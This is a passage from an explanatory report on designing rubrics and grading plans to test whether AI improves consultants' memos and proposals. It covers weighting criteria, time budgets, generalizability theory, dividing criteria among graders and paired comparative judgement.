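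Danielson and Ekenberg (2017), in *Trade-Offs for Ordinal Ranking Methods in Multi-criteria Decisions*, show how much this matters. They simulated two million decisions, each with a set of "true" weights, and counted how often a formula picked the option that was best under those weights. In some simulations, every set of weights that fitted the order was equally likely, as the centroid formula assumes. In others, the simulated person gave each criterion a separate score between 0 and 100, and the researchers scaled the scores to add up to 100%, which tends to produce more even weights. The table shows how often each formula found the best of nine options on nine criteria.

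| Where the true weights come from | Equal weights | Rank-order centroid | Sum reciprocal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any set that fits the order is equally likely | 50.1% | 83.5% | 81.2% |
| Separate importance scores, then scaled | 62.3% | 76.3% | 83.0% |

The sum reciprocal method did well under both assumptions. *An Empirical Comparison of Rank-Based Surrogate Weights in Additive Multiattribute Decision Analysis* found that it also came closest to the weights real people gave. The centroid formula did relatively poorly in that comparison, though it had done well in simulations. A rule that gives each criterion 0.716 times the weight of the one above it did about as well as the sum reciprocal method on most measures. With ten criteria, that rule would put 84% of the weight on the top five. The better formulas differ in the details, but all of them put at least about three-quarters of the weight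 on the top half of the list.

Ranks leave out how much more one criterion matters than another. *Attribute weighting methods and decision quality in the presence of response error* simulated people who make random mistakes when they judge weights, and in some conditions direct judgements of those differences still beat weights based on ranks. If the firm's experts can give swing points with confidence, the firm should use them.

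Equal weights look poor in these simulations but have a strong record elsewhere. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), Dawes reviewed cases where simply adding up relevant predictors forecast an outcome, such as students' later grades, better than experts' overall judgement did. He thought experts were good at choosing predictors but bad at combining them.

The two findings are compatible because Danielson and Ekenberg gave each option random, unrelated values on the criteria, whereas real qualities often go together. A memo that is better than another on every criterion gets a higher total whatever the weights are, so weights matter only when memos have different strengths. With ten unrelated criteria, totals using equal weights and centroid weights would have a correlation of 0.77. If every pair of criteria had a correlation of 0.3, the two totals would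 have a correlation of 0.94.

In the thesis study, Gursahaney and colleagues compared the supervisors' weights for 35 criteria with the default weights of an AI system that grades theses. The two sets of weights differed by 4.3 percentage points on average, and by 16 on one criterion, the academic positioning of the introduction, which the AI system weighted more heavily. They then had the system grade 80 theses with the supervisors' weights. The average gap between its scores and the human scores fell only from 11.18% to 10.85% in the best of four versions, which could easily be chance. Two supervisors who graded the same thesis differed by 4.44%.

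In this case, the weights mattered much less than how the grader applied the criteria. The supervisors who gave the weights were not necessarily the ones who graded the theses, and what they said they valued may differ from how they mark. The study also reweighted the criteria without removing any, so it does not show that the AI system could have done as well with a shorter list.

### What a dropped criterion costs

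The firm can estimate how closely scores from a short list would match those from the full one. If scores on the criteria are unrelated and equally spread out, the squared correlation between the short-list and full-list totals equals the kept criteria's share of the sum of squared weights. With centroid weights, the top five of ten criteria account for 95% of that sum, so the correlation is about 0.98. The table also shows results for equal weights and for overlapping criteria.

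| Weights in the full list | Criteria unrelated | Every pair has a correlation of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.71 | 0.92 |
| Rank-order centroid | 0.98 | 0.99 |

If the experts can tell major criteria from minor ones, dropping the five lowest-ranked of the ten barely changes which memos score best. If all ten matter equally, dropping five changes the results more, though overlap between the criteria makes up for much of the loss.

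But a total that is accurate for most memos can still mislead about the effect of AI. Goel and colleagues trained a model to write better research plans and had experts compare its plans with the original model's. The trained model's plans won 70% of the comparisons overall and 77.1% on meeting the requirements of the research goal. They won only 43.7% on clarity and 36.4% on feasibility, which covered unnecessary steps and complexity. An evaluator who had dropped clarity and feasibility would still have picked the right winner but would have missed that training made the plans harder to carry out.

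A low-ranked criterion may also be the only one that catches a particular error. When Farrow and colleagues removed the criteria that checked specific medical facts, far more of the comparisons between correct and false answers ended in a tie. The firm checks separately for invented sources, but before its experts drop a criterion, they should check whether it is the only one that catches some other error.

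If a rubric already has weights, an evaluator can compare the work saved by dropping criteria with the weight lost. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested two AI graders on a benchmark of research questions with 931 criteria, each weighted by the benchmark's creators as 1 (nice to have), 2 (supporting) or 3 (core). Dropping the nice-to-have criteria would have saved 35% of the judgements and lost 20% of the total weight.

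The graders also agreed slightly less on the nice-to-have criteria (kappa 0.48) than on the core (0.53) or supporting ones (0.57). On reports from the best of the three AI systems tested, however, agreement was lowest on the core criteria, at 0.31. Cutting the lowest-ranked criteria first may therefore make scores slightly more reliable, but the most important criteria are not always the easiest to judge. Human graders may show a different pattern.

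### Criteria that nearly every output meets

A yes-or-no criterion separates two memos only if one meets it and the other does not. If a share p of all memos meet it, the chance that two randomly picked memos differ is 2 × p × (1 − p). That is 50% when half of the memos meet the criterion, 18% when 90% do, and zero when all do. In JudgmentBench, the test of legal work, most comparisons on single criteria were ties.

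Agreement between graders also becomes hard to interpret. Rao and Callison-Burch found that, for one criterion in a chemistry exam, an AI grader matched the human grade on 27 of 29 answers, yet kappa was 0. Nearly every student had met the criterion, so a grader could have done equally well by always answering yes.

AI can move a criterion into this range. *When AI Can Build It, What Should We Assess?* (Shakiba, 2026) describes a University of Sydney engineering course in which 87 students could use AI for much of their work. With AI, students easily met criteria such as installable software and basic code structure. They still differed widely in how well they combined the parts of a system, diagnosed failures and justified trade-offs. The course then gave more weight to integration and to improvements over the students' earlier work. Shakiba relies on teachers' observations in one course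 and gives no marks from before AI for comparison.

The consulting firm should be careful about copying this change. Shakiba wanted to know what the students could do, so work that AI did for them was weak evidence. The firm wants to know whether AI improves memos, and the improvement may be in the criteria that AI makes easy to meet. Suppose 10 of the 20 memos written without AI name their sources, and all 20 AI-assisted memos do. This criterion does not separate the AI-assisted memos from one another, but it shows a 50-percentage-point difference between the groups. If the firm piloted its rubric only on AI-assisted memos, it would drop the criterion and lose what may be its clearest result.

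The pilot should therefore include both kinds of memo. Ten memos, five of each kind, would be a better basis for dropping a criterion than five in all. If 70% of all memos meet a criterion, there is a 17% chance that five pilot memos will all meet it, but only a 3% chance that ten will.

*RARE* (2026), a method for training AI models, goes further and replaces criteria on which every output gets full marks. An AI model compares the outputs for real differences in quality and writes new criteria to capture them. The firm could do something similar with its pilot memos, but not with the 40 it is studying.

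A criterion can separate memos well in a pilot without measuring anything useful. The number of commas, for example, would differ between almost any two memos. *RubricCraft* (2026), which tests ways of grading AI outputs, warns that greater separation does not by itself make grading better. The firm should therefore start with the important criteria and use the pilot to see which of them vary. If almost every memo meets an important criterion, the firm can move it to the pass-or-fail checks, where a failure will still show up.

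### Criteria that graders discover while grading

The main objection to this procedure is that experts may not know what matters until they have graded something. Shankar and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, studied people who graded AI outputs with a tool that turned their criteria into automatic checks. Five participants wanted to add criteria after seeing new kinds of bad output. Others refined criteria they already had. One noticed that some outputs copied a hashtag from the original tweet, while others named the same company without the hashtag symbol. A rule about hashtags would have to address that difference.

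Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift and describe it as a catch-22, because people need criteria to grade but also need to grade to work out their criteria. If they are right, the firm's experts will confidently rank ten criteria and omit another that they would have ranked third if they had graded some work first.

*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) also found that experts added and refined criteria after seeing outputs, but it questions how much they were really learning. Some may only have reacted to features of the particular outputs in front of them. A criterion added this way could bias the firm's comparison, like the earlier one that rewarded tables of risks.

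The firm can let most of the drift happen in the pilot. Before ranking any criteria, its experts would read the ten pilot memos, give each an overall grade, and write down what made the weak ones weak. They would then add any missing criteria, rank them all, and test the shortened list on the same memos. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* suggests that lay users can also contribute, mainly on clarity, format and tone. Someone who has worked for the client could therefore help by reading the pilot memos.

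A pilot of ten memos will reveal common faults but not all the rare ones. It has a 97% chance of including at least one example of a fault that affects 30% of memos, and a 65% chance for a fault that affects 10%. Using 20 memos would raise the latter only to 88%.

The scoresheet can have one open comment field for faults that the pilot misses, where graders note anything important that the criteria do not cover. At half a minute each, these comments add about an hour across all 120 gradings. They should not change how graders score the registered criteria.

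After the grading, someone who does not know which memos are AI-assisted can sort the comments. *Feedback-to-Rubrics* has a useful rule for revising criteria, which is to sharpen an existing one first and add a new one only for a recurring concern that the others can't express. The firm would apply any change to its next study. In the current study, it can report how often each concern came up in the two groups, separately from the registered score. If several graders write that a memo's advice would break import law, the firm should tell readers, even though no criterion mentioned the law.

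## How does a time budget set the number of criteria?

The consulting firm can use its ranked list to decide which criteria to cut first, but the number it can keep depends on how many hours its graders have. A short equation gives the maximum number of criteria that fit in those hours. Using the maximum may not be best, because the firm could use some of that time to get a second opinion on each output.

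### The budget equation

A grader reads each output once, however long the rubric is, and then spends some time on each criterion. The total is therefore

total minutes = outputs × graders per output × (reading minutes + minutes per criterion × criteria).

Three graders who each spend five minutes reading each of the 40 memos and one minute scoring it on each of 25 criteria need 40 × 3 × (5 + 25) = 3,600 minutes in total.

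Suppose the firm has the same 3,600 minutes for its next study, this time from five graders with 12 hours each. The outputs are 60 client proposals, half of them written with AI. A proposal takes 15 minutes to read, and each criterion takes 2.5 minutes to judge. The firm has an hour of grading time per proposal and has to decide how many graders should split that hour.

| Graders per proposal | Minutes for each grader | Left after reading | Criteria | Judgements in the whole study |
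|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 45 | 18 | 1,080 |
| 2 | 30 | 15 | 6 | 720 |
| 3 | 20 | 5 | 2 | 360 |

Adding a second grader to one cuts the list of criteria by two-thirds rather than half, because the second grader also has to read the proposal. With four graders, reading would take up the whole hour.

Training, hidden repeats and regrading also come out of the 3,600 minutes. If they take 10%, the hour shrinks to 54 minutes. One grader could then judge 15 criteria instead of 18, and two graders could judge four instead of six. A small overrun cuts a larger share of the criteria when reading takes up more of the hour.

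The firm should measure both times in its pilot, since they vary a lot between studies. Feng and colleagues' physicians needed about 25 seconds per criterion, including reading. *Eye of Judgement* (Martynov, Mordasheva and colleagues, 2025) describes POLLUX, a Russian-language test of AI models whose graders took 3.1 minutes per criterion and had to justify every score in writing.

### Which plan measures best

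Generalizability theory, which Cronbach and colleagues set out in a 1972 book, is a way to predict how reliable a grading plan will be before anyone carries it out. Older test theory puts all measurement error into a single term. As Brennan (1992), in *Generalizability Theory*, explains, the newer theory separates the sources of error, so an evaluator can see what would reduce each of them. The proposals have three:

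- **Output-by-grader variance.** Graders differ in taste and strictness, so a proposal's score depends on who happens to read it. More graders reduce this error.
- **Output-by-criterion variance.** Proposals have different strengths, so a score depends on which criteria happen to be on the list. More criteria reduce this error.
- **Residual variance.** A grader may misread a paragraph or judge one point oddly. More graders and more criteria both help.

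With g graders per output and k criteria that count equally,

error variance = (output-by-grader variance) / g + (output-by-criterion variance) / k + (residual variance) / (g × k).

Reliability is the variance of the true differences between proposals divided by the sum of that variance and the error variance. Suppose, for illustration, that the true differences have a variance of 1.0 and the three sources of error have variances of 0.4, 0.5 and 1.0.

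| Grading plan | Error from graders | Error from criteria | Residual error | Total error | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One grader, 18 criteria | 0.400 | 0.028 | 0.056 | 0.483 | 0.67 |
| Two graders, six criteria | 0.200 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.367 | 0.73 |
| Three graders, two criteria | 0.133 | 0.250 | 0.167 | 0.550 | 0.65 |

Two graders give the most reliable scores, although together they make a third fewer judgements than one grader with 18 criteria. Most of the error in the one-grader plan comes from relying on one person's taste, and adding criteria does not reduce that error. Even with unlimited criteria, one grader's reliability could not exceed 1 / 1.4, or 0.71.

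Adding a second marker made marks more consistent in a 1964 school exam experiment described in the *Review of double marking research* (2014). Four biology teachers marked the same 290 scripts. Their marks had an average correlation of 0.64, which rose to 0.84 when the researcher averaged the teachers' marks in pairs. The standard formula for pooling raters predicts only 0.78, so the gain may have been unusually large, or some of the pairs may have shared a teacher.

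### Finding the best number of criteria

*Maximizing the coefficient of generalizability under the constraint of limited resources* (Sanders, Theunissen and Baas, 1989) combines the error formula with a budget. In its example, each essay question costs $40, and having one rater mark everyone's answers to it costs another $80. The most reliable test within a $3,000 budget has eight questions and four raters, costs $2,880 and has a reliability of 0.83. Seven questions and three raters cost about a third less and still reach 0.79, so a plan near the best one is often good enough.

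The same approach works for the proposals. Let B be the grading minutes available per output, r the reading time and m the minutes per criterion. The budget allows g = B / (r + m × k) graders. Putting this into the error formula and finding the value of k with the smallest error gives

k = √((output-by-criterion variance × B + residual variance × r) / (output-by-grader variance × m)).

For the proposals, this is √((0.5 × 60 + 1.0 × 15) / (0.4 × 2.5)) = √45, or about 6.7 criteria. The budget then allows 1.9 graders, so the nearest whole-number plan is two graders with six criteria.

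The best number of criteria changes slowly because the formula takes a square root. Halving the time needed to judge each criterion would raise it only from 6.7 to 9.5. The best number also depends on how much graders disagree. If the output-by-grader variance were 0.1 instead of 0.4, the formula would give 13.4 criteria and 1.2 graders. In whole numbers, one grader with 18 criteria is better than two graders with six each whenever this variance is below about 0.17.

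*Examining rater and occasion influences in observational assessments* looked at ratings of students in clinical training. Differences between raters accounted for 59% of the variance in scores, and differences between students for only 23%. Its figures imply a reliability of 0.27 when one rater assesses a student twice, and 0.39 when two raters assess the student once each.

The opposite happened in a test for managers, where candidates work through the papers in an imaginary in-tray. According to *Using Generalizability Theory and Many-Facet Rasch Model to Evaluate In-Basket Tests*, one rater scoring seven items reaches 0.90, while five raters scoring three items reach only 0.83. But an extra item may give the candidate a new task, whereas an extra criterion only makes the grader look at the same proposal again, so the firm can expect less from a longer rubric than these figures suggest.

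A brand loyalty questionnaire is closer to a rubric in this respect, since its questions all concern the same attitude. Marcoulides and Goldstein report in *Maximizing the Reliability of Marketing Measures Under Budget Constraints* that going from five questions to ten raised reliability from 0.79 to 0.84. Asking the same five questions on three occasions raised it to 0.91, but required 15 answers per person instead of ten.

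The firm can estimate its own variances by having every grader score every pilot output on every criterion. Brennan recommends this fully crossed design because it lets an evaluator predict the reliability of many other plans. If graders' average scores for a proposal differ by more than their scattered disagreements on single criteria can explain, the excess is output-by-grader variance. Ten pilot proposals will give only rough estimates, but they may be enough to tell a variance of 0.1 from one of 0.4.

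### A sample of criteria or the whole of quality

The error formula treats the criteria as a sample from a longer list that the firm could equally have used. If the firm cares only about the criteria on its list, the output-by-criterion variance counts as part of what it wants to measure rather than as error, so reliability is higher. In Brennan's example of a writing test with three essay topics and two raters, reliability rises from 0.74 to 0.88 when the topics are treated as fixed.

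For the proposals, this change would reverse the result. One grader with 18 criteria would have a reliability of 0.69, two graders with six would have 0.79, and three graders with two would have 0.81. The last plan would be the most reliable, but it would measure only two qualities of each proposal. Brennan warns that results from a fixed set don't support conclusions about any other set. The firm's criteria fall somewhere between a fixed set and a random sample, because it chose them for their importance but still wants to know about the proposals' quality in general.

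### The effect of tired graders

Each grader works 12 hours under all three plans, but makes 216 judgements under the one-grader plan, compared with 144 and 72 under the others. Graders in the one-grader plan also spend an hour on each proposal.

Suppose this makes graders careless and doubles the residual variance to 2.0. Reliability falls only from 0.67 to 0.65, because random slips on 18 criteria largely cancel out. Reliability would fall further if tired graders stopped judging each point separately and relied on their general impression of the proposal, because their errors would then run in the same direction across all 18 criteria. If this raised the output-by-grader variance from 0.4 to 0.6, reliability would fall to 0.59, or to 0.58 if the residual variance also doubled.

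No experiment has measured these increases for expert graders, and a well-rested grader might show neither. Two-hour sessions with breaks should reduce both. But the one-grader plan was already behind, so it would have to tire people less than the other plans do to catch up.

### More outputs or more opinions

Reliability in this sense matters most when the firm wants to tell individual proposals apart, for example to give each consultant feedback. If it only wants to know whether AI raises the average, it can instead grade twice as many proposals once each.

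With 120 proposals, one grader per proposal and six criteria, the grading still takes 3,600 minutes. Each score is less accurate, but because there are more scores, the standard error of the difference between the two groups' averages (how much that difference would vary by chance) falls from about 0.30 to 0.23. However, consultants would have to write another 60 proposals, which would probably cost far more than grading them.

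For *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) collected nearly 140,000 ratings of translated passages from professional translators, with three people rating each translation. They simulated many smaller studies by repeatedly drawing subsets of these ratings, then checked how often a second study confirmed all the significant differences between translation systems found in the first. At the same total number of ratings, studies that rated each document once were consistently more stable than studies that rated half as many documents twice.

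If a grader likes the way AI writes, grading more proposals will not remove that preference's effect on the group averages. *Ask Which, Not How Good (2026)* makes the same point about AI graders comparing AI systems. It says that running more test items is futile against a grader's liking for a particular system, and that only additional graders can average it out. The firm gets some of this averaging even if it grades each proposal only once, provided all five graders share the work.

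Each grader should also receive equal numbers of proposals from the two groups, so that a strict grader lowers both averages equally. Riley and colleagues used a stricter rule, giving the same grader every system's translation of a given text. In one of their two language pairs, this roughly doubled stability compared with assigning translations without the rule.

Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in *Forest vs Tree*. They simulated comparisons between two AI models, using five sets of human judgements on questions such as whether a social media comment is toxic. For a fixed number of ratings, they varied how many comments people rated and how many people rated each comment. The best split depended on the measure. When they compared the models with the majority's answer on the toxicity data, they needed about 2,500 ratings to tell the models apart,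 and one rating per comment worked best. When they compared the models with the full spread of answers, 1,000 ratings were enough, and 120 ratings on each of about eight comments worked best.

In a later summary, *Building better AI benchmarks*, Korn and Welty (2026) argue that the usual one to five raters are often too few, and that evaluators who want to capture differences of opinion often need more than ten. Expert evaluations can rarely use that many. Ten graders would spend 150 minutes between them just reading one proposal, so reading 24 proposals would use the firm's whole time budget and leave none for grading.

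Pandita and colleagues did not check the simulation against newly collected data, and it treats every rating as independent, although real raters have lasting habits. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling (2026)* includes those habits and finds that evaluators need larger budgets as a result.

The two results are compatible because they apply to different questions. A firm that wants to know whether AI improves the average proposal should collect many proposals and grade each once or twice, but it needs several opinions on each proposal to find out whether experts disagree more about AI-assisted ones.

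### Spending less time on each judgement

An evaluator can also ask graders to record less. The translators in Riley and colleagues' study used Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), in which experts mark every error in a translation, choose its type from a set of categories, and label it minor or major. A formula then turns the errors into a score. *Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) tested a simpler method in which graders still mark each error as minor or major, but skip the type and finish with an overall score from 0 to 100.

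The researchers compared the two methods on English-to-German translations by 12 systems and one human. The median time per paragraph was 29 seconds with the lighter method and 38 with MQM. Averaging each person's median gives a larger gap, 34 seconds against 49. MQM experts also earned twice as much per hour, so based on the 29- and 38-second medians, the lighter method cost about 38% as much per paragraph.

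The lighter method and MQM ranked the systems equally well, each putting 95% of the pairs of systems in the same order as an earlier, more careful MQM exercise. The researchers also replaced part of a translation with random words. MQM graders marked this planted error 76% of the time, compared with 56% for graders using the lighter method. But graders using the lighter method more often gave the damaged version a worse score, in 86% of cases compared with 78% for MQM. Different people used each method, so some of these differences may come from the graders.

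The lighter method loses the breakdown by type of error, which a developer would need to improve a system. Kocmi and colleagues accept this because they aim to evaluate systems, not to diagnose them. The consulting firm could similarly save time by dropping written reasons for minor criteria. If that cut the time per criterion by a quarter, from 2.5 minutes to just under 1.9, two graders could judge eight criteria instead of six.

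Graders in both groups also sped up as they worked, by about 0.2 seconds with each paragraph. Times from the first few outputs of a pilot will therefore overstate how long the full study will take, but a firm that plans on the faster pace is assuming that its graders will stay careful.

Examination boards face the same trade-off. *Multiple marking using the levels only method for A level English Literature* explores whether examiners could mark in less detail, so that several have time to mark each essay.

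### Covering more criteria in the same hours

If two graders read each proposal anyway, they can judge different criteria. The table compares four ways to use the same 3,600 minutes, with the illustrative variances used before.

| What the graders do | Criteria covered | Opinions on each criterion | Reliability of the total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both judge the same six | 6 | 2 | 0.73 |
| Each judges a different six | 12 | 1 | 0.75 |
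| Each judges six, of which two are shared | 10 | 2 on the shared ones, 1 on the rest | 0.75 |
| Both judge the same four, and 20 proposals get 12 more | 4 on all, 16 on a third | 2 on the four, 1 on the rest | 0.69 for the four |

Dividing the criteria between two raters doubles the length of the list without making the total score less reliable. The two raters' tastes still balance each other in the total, and 12 criteria represent a proposal better than six do. There is a similar gain in Brennan's writing test, where reliability is 0.76 when each of the three topics has its own pair of raters and 0.74 when one pair marks all three. Using separate pairs takes six raters instead of two, but two people still read each answer.

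Examination boards in England often divide scripts this way, giving different questions to different examiners. The *Review of literature on item level marking research* (2014) lists several benefits. One examiner's harsh mark tends to cancel another's generous one, an impression from one answer cannot affect the marks for the next, and a board can match questions to examiners' expertise. Pinot de Moira (2012), in *Why item mark?*, found that having more than one examiner helps even when a script has only two questions.

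However, a grader has to read nearly all of a proposal to judge whether its evidence supports its conclusion, whereas an examiner can mark question 3 of an exam without reading question 7. If the firm divided its criteria among three graders, reading would take 45 of the 60 minutes, and together they could cover only six criteria.

The other drawback is that most criteria have only one grader. If that grader misunderstands "realism of the market estimates", there is no second score to expose the mistake. The total may be reliable even when the separate scores are not, so the firm should be cautious about reporting that AI helped on one criterion and not on another.

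Planned overlap reduces this problem. With two shared criteria, the firm can check throughout the study whether its graders apply the rubric the same way. The firm should also rotate the sets, so that each grader judges one set on some proposals and the other set on the rest. Otherwise a strict grader could make one set of criteria look harder than the other. Agreement on the shared criteria is weak evidence that graders would agree on the eight that only one person judges, so the shared ones should include a criterion that graders are likely to interpret differently.

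### Specialist panels

An evaluator can give each criterion to the people who know most about it instead of dividing the criteria at random. POLLUX used 66 criteria, of which about 16 applied to any one answer, and assigned them to panels of specialists in fields such as law, science, journalism and programming. Editors and a general panel judged broader qualities. Together they graded 11,500 answers by seven AI models.

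Martynov and colleagues had five people judge whether an answer had a critical fault, three judge general and subjective qualities, and two judge the specialised criteria. They say they used only two for the specialised criteria because they did not have enough experts. In 9.6% of the final results, the two graders disagreed and there was no third to break the tie. The specialists who handled technical problems and factual questions were available only briefly, so they graded answers from three of the seven models.

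The grading took 24,447 hours, more than two hours per answer, and cost $262,316 at an average of $10.73 an hour. The same hours would cost over $2.4 million at the $100 an hour that Starace and colleagues assumed for machine learning experts.

A specialist makes sense for the consulting firm when its other graders lack the knowledge to judge a criterion, such as whether a proposal complies with import law. A lawyer would need 15 hours to read all 60 proposals in full, before any grading. Sending only the relevant pages would save much of this time, but the lawyer might then miss a legal problem elsewhere in the proposal.

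### Brief grading for all, detailed grading for some

The last row of the table divides the outputs instead of the criteria. Two graders judge every proposal on four criteria, which takes 60 × 2 × (15 + 10), or 3,000 minutes. The remaining 600 minutes cover 12 further criteria on 20 proposals, at 30 minutes per proposal. This works only if one of the two graders continues straight after the four-criterion grading, without rereading the proposal. A new grader would have to read each proposal first, so the same time would cover only 13 proposals.

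The firm should draw the 20 proposals at random, ten from each group. If it chose proposals with the lowest scores or the most surprising content, the detailed results would not represent the rest. Graders should learn that a proposal is in the sample only after they have submitted its four brief scores, or they may read it more carefully than the others.

Under this plan, the reliability of the score that covers all the proposals falls from 0.73 to 0.69, and the detailed results are imprecise. If about half of all proposals meet some yes-or-no criterion, the difference between two groups of ten would have a margin of error of about 44 percentage points, compared with 25 if graders checked all 60 proposals. The firm can use the detailed grading to look for possible reasons one group scored higher, but it can confirm only very large differences.

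Grading only a sample can also miss rare faults. If three of the 60 proposals cite an invented source, a random sample of 20 will include none of them 29% of the time. The firm's separate check for invented sources should therefore cover all 60 proposals.

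## Is it better to rank the outputs than to score them?

The consulting firm's graders could read two proposals at a time and say which is better, instead of scoring each one on a list of criteria. In the most direct test of this method, lawyers who compared legal documents in pairs put them in the intended order more often than lawyers who used rubrics, and took less than half as long per judgement. But much of their advantage may have come from a preference for longer documents.

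### From handwriting samples to school portfolios

The theory dates from Thurstone's 1927 paper *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, in which he considered how people judge things like handwriting samples. Their impressions fluctuate, so someone who looks at the same sample twice may think it is better the second time. These fluctuations often reverse a person's preference between two samples of similar quality, but rarely do so when the samples are far apart in quality. The share of comparisons that a sample wins therefore shows how far ahead it is.

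In Thurstone's simplest version, the distance between two samples is √2 times the z-score of the share of judgments that favor one over the other. The z-score is the point on a standard normal curve with that share of the area below it. If judges prefer sample A to sample B 76% of the time, the z-score is 0.71, and A is better by about one standard deviation of people's impressions of a single sample.

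Alastair Pollitt, a Cambridge exam researcher, promoted comparative judgement for schools. *Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement (ACJ) as an assessment tool* (Kimbell, 2021) quotes his argument that a judge's personal standard cancels out in a comparison. A lenient judge may consider two essays thorough and a strict judge neither, but they can still agree on which is more thorough. Pollitt's *Comparative judgement for assessment* (2012) points out that marking is little more than two centuries old and spread as the number of university graduates grew. He presents comparison as closer to the holistic judgement that he assumes came before marking.

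In an early trial that Kimbell describes, six researchers each made 40 comparisons among 20 paper portfolios. Their ranking had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the ranking from an earlier project, but they often had to wait for a portfolio that someone else was reading. Putting the portfolios online solved that problem.

### The Bradley-Terry model

Evaluators now usually turn comparisons into a scale with the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each output a strength, and the chance that A beats B is

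strength of A / (strength of A + strength of B).

Suppose the firm's graders compare three proposals in pairs, judging each pair 12 times. Proposal A wins 17 of its 24 comparisons, B wins 12 and C wins 7. The model finds the strengths that would lead each proposal to win, on average, as often as it did. Only the ratios matter, so C's strength can be set to 1, which makes B's 1.83 and A's 3.35.

| Pair | Wins for the first proposal | Observed share | Share according to the model |
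|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 8 of 12 | 67% | 65% |
| B against C | 8 of 12 | 67% | 65% |
| A against C | 9 of 12 | 75% | 77% |

The model can also predict the result for a pair that nobody compared. If the last row were missing, the other two would give odds of 2 to 1 for A over B and for B over C. Multiplying them gives odds of 4 to 1 for A over C, a win rate of 80%.

### Choosing among 1,770 pairs

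The firm's 60 proposals form 60 × 59 / 2, or 1,770, pairs. If reading each proposal takes 15 minutes and choosing between the two takes five, each comparison takes 35 minutes, and comparing every pair would take more than 1,000 hours. The firm has 60 hours, enough for about 100 comparisons.

Because the model links proposals through shared opponents, the firm can compare a sample of the pairs instead of all of them. In the online project that Kimbell describes, 28 judges made 3,416 comparisons of about 350 portfolios. That is less than 6% of the roughly 61,000 possible pairs, but each portfolio still appeared about 20 times. With 100 comparisons, each of the firm's proposals would appear only three or four times. An average proposal that appears three times has a one-in-eight chance of winning all three comparisons, and if it did, the basic model would estimate its strength as infinite.

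A hundred comparisons are more useful if the firm only wants to know whether AI helps. It can pair each AI-assisted proposal with one written without AI and count how often the AI-assisted one wins. The margin of error would be about 10 percentage points, or somewhat more because the same proposals and graders recur. All the proposals should answer the same brief, or graders may prefer a proposal because its brief was easier.

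### Sixty history answers

*Marking reliability studies 2017*, a 2018 report by Holmes, Black and Morin from England's exam regulator Ofqual, tested three methods on 60 answers to each of three history questions. Some examiners marked the answers with the official mark scheme. Teams of 12 to 15 examiners also ranked all 60 answers and, as a separate task, compared random pairs online.

The three methods produced similar orders, with average correlations between 0.85 and 0.90. Individual examiners' rankings matched the principal examiner's about as well as their marks did (correlations of 0.59 and 0.57), so ranking the answers did not make individual examiners noticeably more reliable.

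The paired comparisons produced only one pooled order, so Holmes and colleagues judged the comparisons by how well they predicted candidates' marks on another history paper. The table shows how long each method took to reach the same accuracy on one of the questions. The researchers had no data on how long marking took, so they assumed it took about as long as ranking.

| Accuracy to match | Marking or ranking, minutes per answer | Paired comparison, minutes per answer |
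|---|---|---|
| One examiner | About 15 | 10.5 |
| Two examiners' average | About 30 | 12.5 |

Paired comparison therefore saved the most time when the alternative was two examiners assessing every answer. But these figures apply only if the evaluator knows exactly when to stop comparing. With only 130 comparisons, enough to match one examiner, the statistical model was close to failing, so a real exam would need extra comparisons.

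Benton and Gallacher got a less favourable result in *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking* (2018), which used 150 English essays. According to Holmes and colleagues' summary, paired comparison predicted pupils' other results about as well as double marking did, but took 23.5 minutes per essay, compared with 14 for double marking.

Benton and Gallacher also turned the marks of 17 examiners into artificial comparisons, in which the essay with the higher mark won. These predicted at least as well as the real comparisons did. This suggests that the method works because it combines many people's judgements, and that comparing may be no easier or more accurate than marking. If so, the firm could get much the same benefit by having more graders give each proposal a quick overall mark.

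Companies that sell the method report much faster times. No More Marking's *How long does it take to assess one class's essays* allows 20 to 30 seconds per comparison and recommends ten comparisons per essay. Ofqual's examiners, who were told to read carefully, averaged about five minutes per comparison. The company also cites Ofqual's study to argue that a teacher could match the reliability of ordinary marking on 30 essays in an hour, but that estimate relies on the company's own figure of 30 seconds per comparison. At the examiners' pace, 30 answers would take a little over five hours, about as long as the company allows for ordinary marking.

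### When adaptive pairing inflates reliability

Comparing an excellent proposal with a terrible one provides little information because the result is almost certain. The information from a comparison is proportional to p × (1 − p), where p is the chance that the first output wins. This product is 0.25 for an even match and 0.09 when one output wins nine times in ten. Adaptive software therefore uses earlier results to pair outputs of similar strength. The software in Kimbell's project first matched portfolios with the same number of wins, as in a chess tournament, and later aimed for pairs with odds of 2 to 1.

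That project reported a scale separation reliability of 0.95. This statistic estimates how much of the spread in the outputs' strengths reflects real differences instead of error. But *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment* (Bramley and Wheadon, 2015) showed in simulations that adaptive pairing can produce values above 0.8 even from random data.

Lucky early wins can cause this. A proposal that wins its first few comparisons by chance will next face other winners. If it then wins half the time, its score stays inflated because the model rates those opponents as strong. The opposite happens to unlucky proposals. The scores spread out, and the reliability formula counts the spread as real differences between proposals.

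The same thing happens with real essays. *The effect of adaptivity on the reliability coefficient in comparative judgement* (Vitello and Bramley, 2017) reports an adaptive study with an apparent reliability of 0.97. When judges compared every possible pair in a subset of the essays, the reliability was 0.82. A separate study with non-adaptive pairs had a reliability of only 0.70, yet its scale agreed slightly better with the principal examiner's marks than the adaptive study's scale did.

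A more convincing check is to have two separate groups of judges compare the same work and see whether their rankings match. *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, by Kinnear, Jones and Davies, lists this split-halves reliability as the other widely used estimate. Kimbell describes a study of International Baccalaureate essays in which the scale separation reliability was 0.95, but the two groups' rankings correlated at only 0.64.

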